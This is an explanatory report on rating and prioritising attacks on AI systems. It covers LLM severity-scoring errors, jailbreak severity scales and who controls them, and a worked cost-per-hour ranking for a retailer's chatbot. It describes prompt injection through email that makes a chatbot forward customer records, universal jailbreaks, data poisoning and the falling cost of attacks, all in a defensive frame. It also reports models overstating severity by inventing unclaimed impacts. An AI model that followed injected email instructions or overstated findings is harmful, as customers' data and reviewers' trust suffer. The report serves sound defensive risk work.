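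Low-severity reports moved up into the higher classes while many of the serious ones stayed where they were. This changed the ranking, so a team could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each. When given an example to follow, one model put 123 reports in the high class, which should have had 77. A team that worked through the reports in that order would spend much of its time on ones that could have waited.

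Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and traced the errors to three habits:

- The models treated possible damage as if it had happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and mentioned what this could lead to. The agreed score included no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated that loss as high.
- They confused how bad the damage was with how far it spread. CVSS scores rise when an attack crosses into a system under separate control, and the models often assumed a crossing because the damage sounded severe.
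- When information was missing, they assumed the worst.

The first habit benefits anyone whose pay depends on severity, since a phrase such as "could lead to" is easy to add. The last habit helps explain why the models missed so many low-severity reports. One plausible route to serious damage is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires confidence that no such route exists, and reports rarely give evidence of that.

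Most of the eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, were old by October 2026, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current ones. Feng and colleagues also tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on three of the reports they had examined closely and on one other, which described software that let users change an account's email address without a password. Opus reasoned that this could let someone take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the report 6.1. When the researchers put the reporter's claims, the observed effects and the unknown facts in separate fields, the score fell to 4.2.

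Whether 4.2 is an improvement depends on which official score is right. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw 3.5, but Huntr's agreed score was 8.1 because it included the takeover. By the study's own standard, the new form made the answer worse. The two official scores differed for three of the four reports that the newer models scored. No model can reliably match both, so some of the 50 percent of answers marked wrong in the main test may be defensible.

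A form with separate fields is still worth trying, since it shows a reviewer which facts a score depends on. Reporters could also exaggerate in the new fields, but a claim in its own field is easier to check than one in the middle of a story. Feng and colleagues also suggest having the model answer only the CVSS questions and using ordinary software to calculate the score. Two of the models gave answers that should have produced a 10 but reported 9.8.

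The same problems could easily affect jailbreak scores. For example, "This could help attackers find flaws in any software" is a claim about capability gain and breadth. A model that treated it as a demonstrated fact would score the jailbreak too high on both axes.

### Companies that score their own models

Anthropic drafted the CJS scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, most of which build or sell AI models. Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies it applies to, just as they doubt software makers that score their own flaws. The scale partly guards against this by letting raters raise a level but not lower it, so a company can't argue for a lower level after an embarrassing total. But a company can still reach CJS-0 on the first axis by judging that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

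Developers already judge how serious reported jailbreaks are. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined a researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards. It may be right, but outsiders can't search its logs to check.

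CNAS wants government agencies to do the scoring. They would have less to gain from a low score than developers would, though they can have interests too. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP. That would help, but developers would still be involved, because AIVSS's founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

Whether outsiders can repeat the scoring may matter more than who owns the scale. An outside laboratory with the original report can repeat a test of capability gain. Discoverability can also be measured, as FAR.AI showed with the prices in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If a developer published the tasks it used and the models it compared, a rival or a university could challenge a CJS-0 score within days.

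### What the scores leave out

None of the jailbreak scales accounts for the product in which a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak has very different consequences in a customer service chatbot than in an agent with access to a company's live systems. It argues that scores should account for what a jailbroken model can reach and what it can do without approval, but predicts that most organisations won't do this work, because few did it for CVSS.

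A CJS-4 jailbreak of the retailer's rented model would be an emergency for the developer, because anyone could use it to get help with hacking. It might cost the retailer little more than usage fees, if strangers used its chatbot for that purpose. An email that makes the chatbot forward customer records could cost the retailer $500,000, but the CJS scale doesn't apply to that kind of attack. The retailer should therefore treat a CJS level mainly as a sign of how quickly the developer is likely to change the model, and keep its own list of what the chatbot can access.

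The scales also don't measure whether anyone has used a jailbreak to cause harm. Discoverability and CNAS's diffusion measure only how many people could use it. Anthropic clearly intends to consider real use, since its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that someone was using to devastate power grids or banks. It promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it had confirmed such a case, and it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Yet if the company found a jailbreak in a criminal's chat logs, no axis would change unless a rater chose to raise the level.

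A severity score can reasonably leave out whether a jailbreak has been used in real misuse, because a team can combine the score with that evidence later, as software defenders do with CVSS and KEV. This only works if somebody publishes the evidence. A developer could do so by adding two fields to every score it releases, the date of the assessment and whether the developer has seen the jailbreak in real misuse.

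## Ranking a backlog of attack findings: a worked example

Severity scores don't account for the product a company builds on a model, so the retailer's two-person team has to rank its own backlog. The team has a folder of papers about attacks on AI. A routine scan has also found an unpatched flaw in the server that runs the chatbot's software, which none of the papers mention. The team wants to know which tasks would prevent the largest loss per hour of work.

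### Merging papers that share a weakness

One fix can address the attacks in forty papers, so the team should list weaknesses rather than papers. To tell weaknesses apart, it can borrow a test from the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), under which software flaws should get separate numbers if each can be fixed independently. An organisation that isn't sure should assign a single number, and it can split the entry later.

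Forty of the papers describe ways to word a jailbreak. The team would respond to all of them with the same filter and the same tests, so they become one entry. Eight papers cover injection through email. They differ in where the attacker puts the instructions, but they all depend on the chatbot following strangers' instructions and being able to send out account data, so they become one entry too. If the team could fix attachment handling separately, attachment attacks could have their own entry.

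The CVE rules also help with later papers. Getting past an inherently imperfect detection method usually doesn't count as a new vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its code contains a specific flaw. No filter for malicious emails is perfect, so a new wording that gets past the retailer's filter belongs under the existing injection entry. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, similarly group jailbreaks by the layer of defence that fails, because a list sorted by attack method doesn't show which defence to strengthen.

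Without merging, the backlog could grow almost without limit. Timm and colleagues calculated that their 67 jailbreak techniques could form more than 100 million combinations. To avoid counting near-copies as separate weaknesses, they measured the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share, divided by the number that appear in either. (They ignored techniques that appear in every jailbreak.) If n jailbreaks work equally well and every pair has the same overlap r, their formula for the effective number of different jailbreaks simplifies to:

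n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Forty jailbreaks with no overlap count as 40. With an overlap of one half, they count as about two.

### Removing attacks that can't reach the chatbot

The team discards papers on face recognition and model theft because the retailer has no cameras and no model of its own. That leaves 85 papers in four groups.

Two of those groups barely apply. In 25 papers, the attacker needs the model's weights, which the AI company keeps private. Another 12 are about data poisoning, and the retailer doesn't train a model. But an attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, and someone could have planted text in the AI company's training data, so the team keeps both entries and gives them very low probabilities. If the retailer later trains the chatbot on old support tickets, the poisoning entry will still be there, and the team can raise its probability.

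### Estimating probability and loss

For each entry, the team estimates the chance of at least one successful attack this year, the total loss if that happens, the share of the risk that a fix would remove, and the hours the fix would take.

Breaking a probability into parts makes it easier to estimate. The team expects one serious injection attempt every two years and thinks one in five would work, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 successful attempts a year. For the server flaw, the team estimates an 80 percent chance that criminals exploit it anywhere and a 10 percent chance that they then reach the retailer, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. An EPSS score would help only with the first of these chances, and only for the next 30 days.

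The team expects someone to jailbreak the chatbot this year, but the likely result is an embarrassing screenshot and a few hours of staff time. It also lowered its estimate of the loss from an injection to $400,000 after finding that the chatbot can see only part of the customer file.

A range shows the uncertainty in an estimate better than a single number does. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years. The retailer's two employees can do something similar if each writes down a low, middle and high figure before they compare their estimates. The table uses their middle figures, which are all invented.

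| Weakness | Papers | Yearly probability | Loss | Share of risk removed | Hours | Loss avoided per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak variants | 40 | 0.9 | $2,000 | 0.3 | 120 | $4.50 |
| Attacks needing model weights | 25 | 0.005 | $20,000 | 0.5 | 200 | $0.25 |
| Data poisoning | 12 | 0.002 | $500,000 | 0.5 | 300 | $1.67 |
| Injection leading to data theft | 8 | 0.1 | $400,000 | 0.7 | 80 | $350 |
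| Unpatched server flaw | 0 | 0.08 | $600,000 | 0.95 | 16 | $2,850 |

The last column comes from this formula:

loss avoided per hour = probability × loss × share removed ÷ hours

For injection, 0.1 × $400,000 × 0.7 = $28,000 a year, and $28,000 ÷ 80 = $350.

### Two ways to order the work

If the team ranks the findings by loss avoided per hour, it should fix the server flaw first, then injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and attacks that need the weights. Ranking them by number of papers would put jailbreaks first, followed by attacks that need the weights, poisoning and, last, the two most valuable fixes, injection and the server flaw.

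All five fixes take 716 hours, or about 18 weeks at forty hours a week. In the first order, the team patches the server in the first week and finishes the injection fix in the third. If it ranked the fixes by number of papers instead, it wouldn't finish either until the eighteenth week. Assuming the risk is spread evenly over the year and a fix helps only once it is complete, the delay would add about $23,500 to the expected loss.

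The number of papers isn't in the formula, so it can affect the ranking only by changing one of the estimates. The example doesn't prove that paper counts mislead real teams, because the two orders could be the same with different invented figures.

The team also has to decide how far down the ranking to go. If an hour of work costs $50, the jailbreak fix costs $6,000 and avoids $540 a year, so it would have to keep working for about 11 years to pay for itself. The team should probably do the first two fixes and leave the other three.

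Security managers often express the same comparison as a return on investment. The FAIR Institute's *Measuring the Return on Cyber Risk Reduction* gives the usual formula, in which ALE is the expected yearly loss, M is the share that a measure removes and C is its cost:

return = (ALE × M − C) / C

The injection attack has an ALE of $40,000. The fix costs $4,000 and is expected to prevent $28,000 of that loss, so its return is ($28,000 − $4,000) / $4,000 = 6, or $6 of net benefit for every dollar spent. If every hour of work costs the same, this formula ranks the fixes in the same order as loss avoided per hour. The FAIR Institute criticises the method for repeating mistakes that other professions have solved, and notes that a prevented loss isn't a return in the normal financial sense. The retailer will never receive the $28,000, and in most years it wouldn't have lost anything even without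 the fix.

### Testing the ranking

The probability of a successful injection is the weakest estimate in the table, because hardly anyone has measured it. If it is ten times too high, the true figure is 1 percent a year and the fix avoids $35 per hour. Injection would still rank second, ahead of jailbreaks at $4.50. The estimate would have to be almost 80 times too high for injection to drop to third.

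At 1 percent, though, the $4,000 fix would save only $2,800 a year, so it would take about 17 months to pay for itself. An error can therefore affect whether a fix is worth doing even if it doesn't change the ranking.

Errors can also combine. If the probability and the loss are both ten times too high, injection is worth only $3.50 per hour and ranks below jailbreaks. The team should test its low figures together as well as one at a time.

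The order of the top two entries is less certain. If the server flaw has a 0.8 percent chance of causing a loss rather than 8 percent, fixing it avoids only $285 of expected loss per hour of work, and the injection fix ranks first. But the server fix takes only 16 hours, so doing it first delays the injection fix by less than half a week. The order of the bottom three hardly matters either, because none of those fixes is worth its cost.

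Timm and colleagues' ranking of models is also more robust than their cost estimates. When they varied how many requests they used to screen each jailbreak, the typical estimated cost of breaking Grok 4.5 ranged from $122 to $925, and the cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro ranged from $285 to about $3,300, but Grok was cheaper to break at every setting.

The team should also check whether a large fix can be split. Perhaps ten of the 80 hours for injection would go into letting the chatbot write only to the address on a customer's account, and that step alone would remove half of the risk. Those ten hours would avoid $2,000 per hour, while the other 70 would avoid about $114 per hour. The team should list the two parts separately and do the first as soon as it has patched the server. After each fix, it should re-estimate the remaining risks, because a chatbot that can't write to strangers is also less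 dangerous when someone jailbreaks it.

### Whether to pay for a more robust model

Another way to reduce the risk is to use a model that is harder to fool. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, AIES 2025) argues that most companies shouldn't pay for one yet. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

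Their model compares an ordinary system with accuracy A and a robust one with accuracy A − z, so z is the accuracy lost. A share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary system succeeds, while the robust system makes mistakes on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs nothing, the two systems break even when:

z = pA

Suppose a system is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks. A robust version would be worth using only if it lost no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it would have to be at least 94.05 percent accurate.

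This result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes cost the same. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their starting equation gives:

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If attacks cost ten times as much, the robust system needs to be only about 86 percent accurate, and if they cost a hundred times as much, 47 percent is enough. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not one whose money a criminal has moved abroad and laundered.

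They then sort nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge by what an average company should do about them:

| Attack | Attacker can only send inputs | Attacker knows some details | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Fooling the model with altered inputs | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

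Only the "realistic" attacks may justify a robust model. "Solvable" attacks can already be handled well by another technique, such as adding random noise to protect personal data. "Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company has been negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that the attacker would probably have an easier option. For example, someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily change the patient's record.

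The paper also examines eight case studies, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In one, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have added fingerprint checks, in-person registration or a digital key instead of improving the face recognition model. They found that robust models helped most after a data theft, or when customers had a copy of the software to study, as with antivirus programs.

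There are good objections to the grid. Its entries rest on the researchers' own judgement, so another team could reasonably fill in some of them differently. The researchers also left out attacks that people carried out by hand, such as the one on Tay. A malicious email to a chatbot is often plain text that someone typed, so the same rule would exclude many of the attacks the retailer faces. The grid also describes an average company. The researchers recommend robust models for some high-risk systems at governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They think everyone else should plan for robust models in the long term, because attackers will turn to AI as other weaknesses disappear.

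Their advice on design is more useful to the retailer than the grid is. They suggest limiting when a model's output can take effect, as a restriction on outgoing email does. They also recommend checking a random sample of a model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on the share that are attacks. The retailer could then replace its guess about injection attempts with a measured range.

### A developer with no past cases

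The AI company that supplies the retailer's model faces a harder problem, because someone might use the model to help kill a large number of people. Suppose this has never happened, and experts put the chance at anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 a year. If such an attack would cause a $100 billion loss, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year, so the same entry could be at the bottom of the company's list or at the top. These averages also don't reflect that nobody can undo such a loss or spread it over many ordinary years.

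The absence of past cases is almost no help in deciding whether a safeguard against a rare attack is worth funding. If the attack would cause $100 billion in losses, a safeguard that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk breaks even when the probability of an attack is 1 in 25,000 a year. By the rule of three, it would take 75,000 years without a case to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

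The company has to use indirect evidence instead, which has its own problems. Experts told the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that uncertain biological data and the practical skill that laboratory work requires make it hard to measure how much AI adds. Many were still confident that meaningful risk reduction was already possible. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the harm expected without AI, then adjusts that estimate using indicators of what AI can do.

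*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use tests of its safeguards to estimate the expected harm per year. Testers try to get answers to a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long it takes them to get past the safeguards. Experts estimate how many people a year would attempt the harm, how long each would keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. The safeguards delay that growth by the time it takes to get past them.

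For example, say ten people a year make an attempt, and each success would cost $1 billion. Eight of the ten give up after four weeks, and two continue for twelve. With an unprotected model, the chance of success is 0.1 percent after four weeks and 1 percent after twelve. The expected harm is:

8 × 0.001 × $1 billion + 2 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $28 million a year

If getting past the safeguards takes eight weeks, the eight less patient people make no progress. The other two take twelve weeks to get as far as they would have in four without the safeguards, so the expected harm falls to 2 × 0.001 × $1 billion = $2 million. Subtracting the harm that would happen without the model gives the model's contribution. If someone then publishes a universal jailbreak, the eight-week delay could shrink to almost nothing, and the estimate would rise back towards $28 million before anyone had been hurt.

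In this scheme, the developer sets a limit on expected harm and keeps testing after release, including with jailbreaks that circulate on social media or the black market. If the estimated harm is heading past the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough, but it would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

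Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model. They also warn that developers who always choose the most cautious figures risk "crying wolf". Both my example numbers and a real developer's could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The simplified model in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters against universal jailbreaks, assumes that the steps of a dangerous process are independent. Under that assumption, safeguards that halved the chance of success at each of ten steps would reduce the overall chance about a thousandfold. But a universal jailbreak could defeat the safeguards at all ten steps at once, removing most of that protection.

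### When to act before anyone is attacked

Waiting for a confirmed attack makes sense when the harm is small and the team can repair it. Otherwise, the team can act on earlier signs.

An upper bound on risk can justify a cheap fix. Even after finding no injections in a sample of 10,000 emails, the retailer could be receiving up to 60 a year. If each had only a one in a thousand chance of stealing data, the yearly risk of theft could be almost 6 percent. The injection fix pays for itself within a year if that risk is above 1.4 percent, so it could be worth doing even though nobody has seen an attack. But a high upper bound doesn't prove that the risk is high. If a fix is expensive and pays off only at the top of the range, the team should first spend a few hours narrowing the range. If the fix doesn't pay off even at the top of the range, the team can leave it.

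A falling attack cost is another warning. A thief who could sell the retailer's records for $5,000 wouldn't spend $20,000 to get them, but might spend $500. The team can note the current cost next to each entry and review the entry when the cost drops. Similarly, the CVE Program allows old encryption in software to be counted as a new vulnerability when advances in computing power make it insecure.

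Developers can compare an attack's cost with what an attacker could afford. Clymer and colleagues worry about novices with less than $30,000. Timm and colleagues estimated a cost of at least $14,200 for the two best-protected models, which is below that limit, so some novices may be able to afford it.

Public tools can quickly lower the cost of an attack. If someone released a toolkit like the one Timm and colleagues used, many more people could realistically attack at the prices they reported. If a free tool works on a copy of the retailer's chatbot, the team should raise its probability estimate that day rather than wait for a victim, much as EPSS accounts for public exploit code.

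For similar reasons, many papers on one weakness can be evidence of how easy it is to exploit. If separate groups have made an attack work on different products with only a customer's access, the attack is probably easy to use. This evidence is stronger when the papers are more independent of each other.

Say the team thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a weakness is easy to exploit, or odds of 1 to 4. A successful test is three times as likely if the weakness is easy to exploit as if it is hard to exploit. One paper reporting a successful test raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43 percent chance. Three independent papers reporting success raise them to 27 to 4, or 87 percent. If the second and third papers only reran the first group's code on the same model, the chance should stay close to 43 percent.

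Papers that report failed attempts should lower the estimate, but researchers seldom publish them, so the team should not read too much into a run of published successes.

The papers' effect on the ranking also depends on the loss. If the team concluded from the eight injection papers that two in five attempts would work instead of one in five, the yearly probability would double to 0.2 and the fix would avoid $700 per hour. The forty jailbreak papers can't have much effect, because the team already expects someone to succeed. Even certainty would raise the value of that fix only from $4.50 to $5 per hour.
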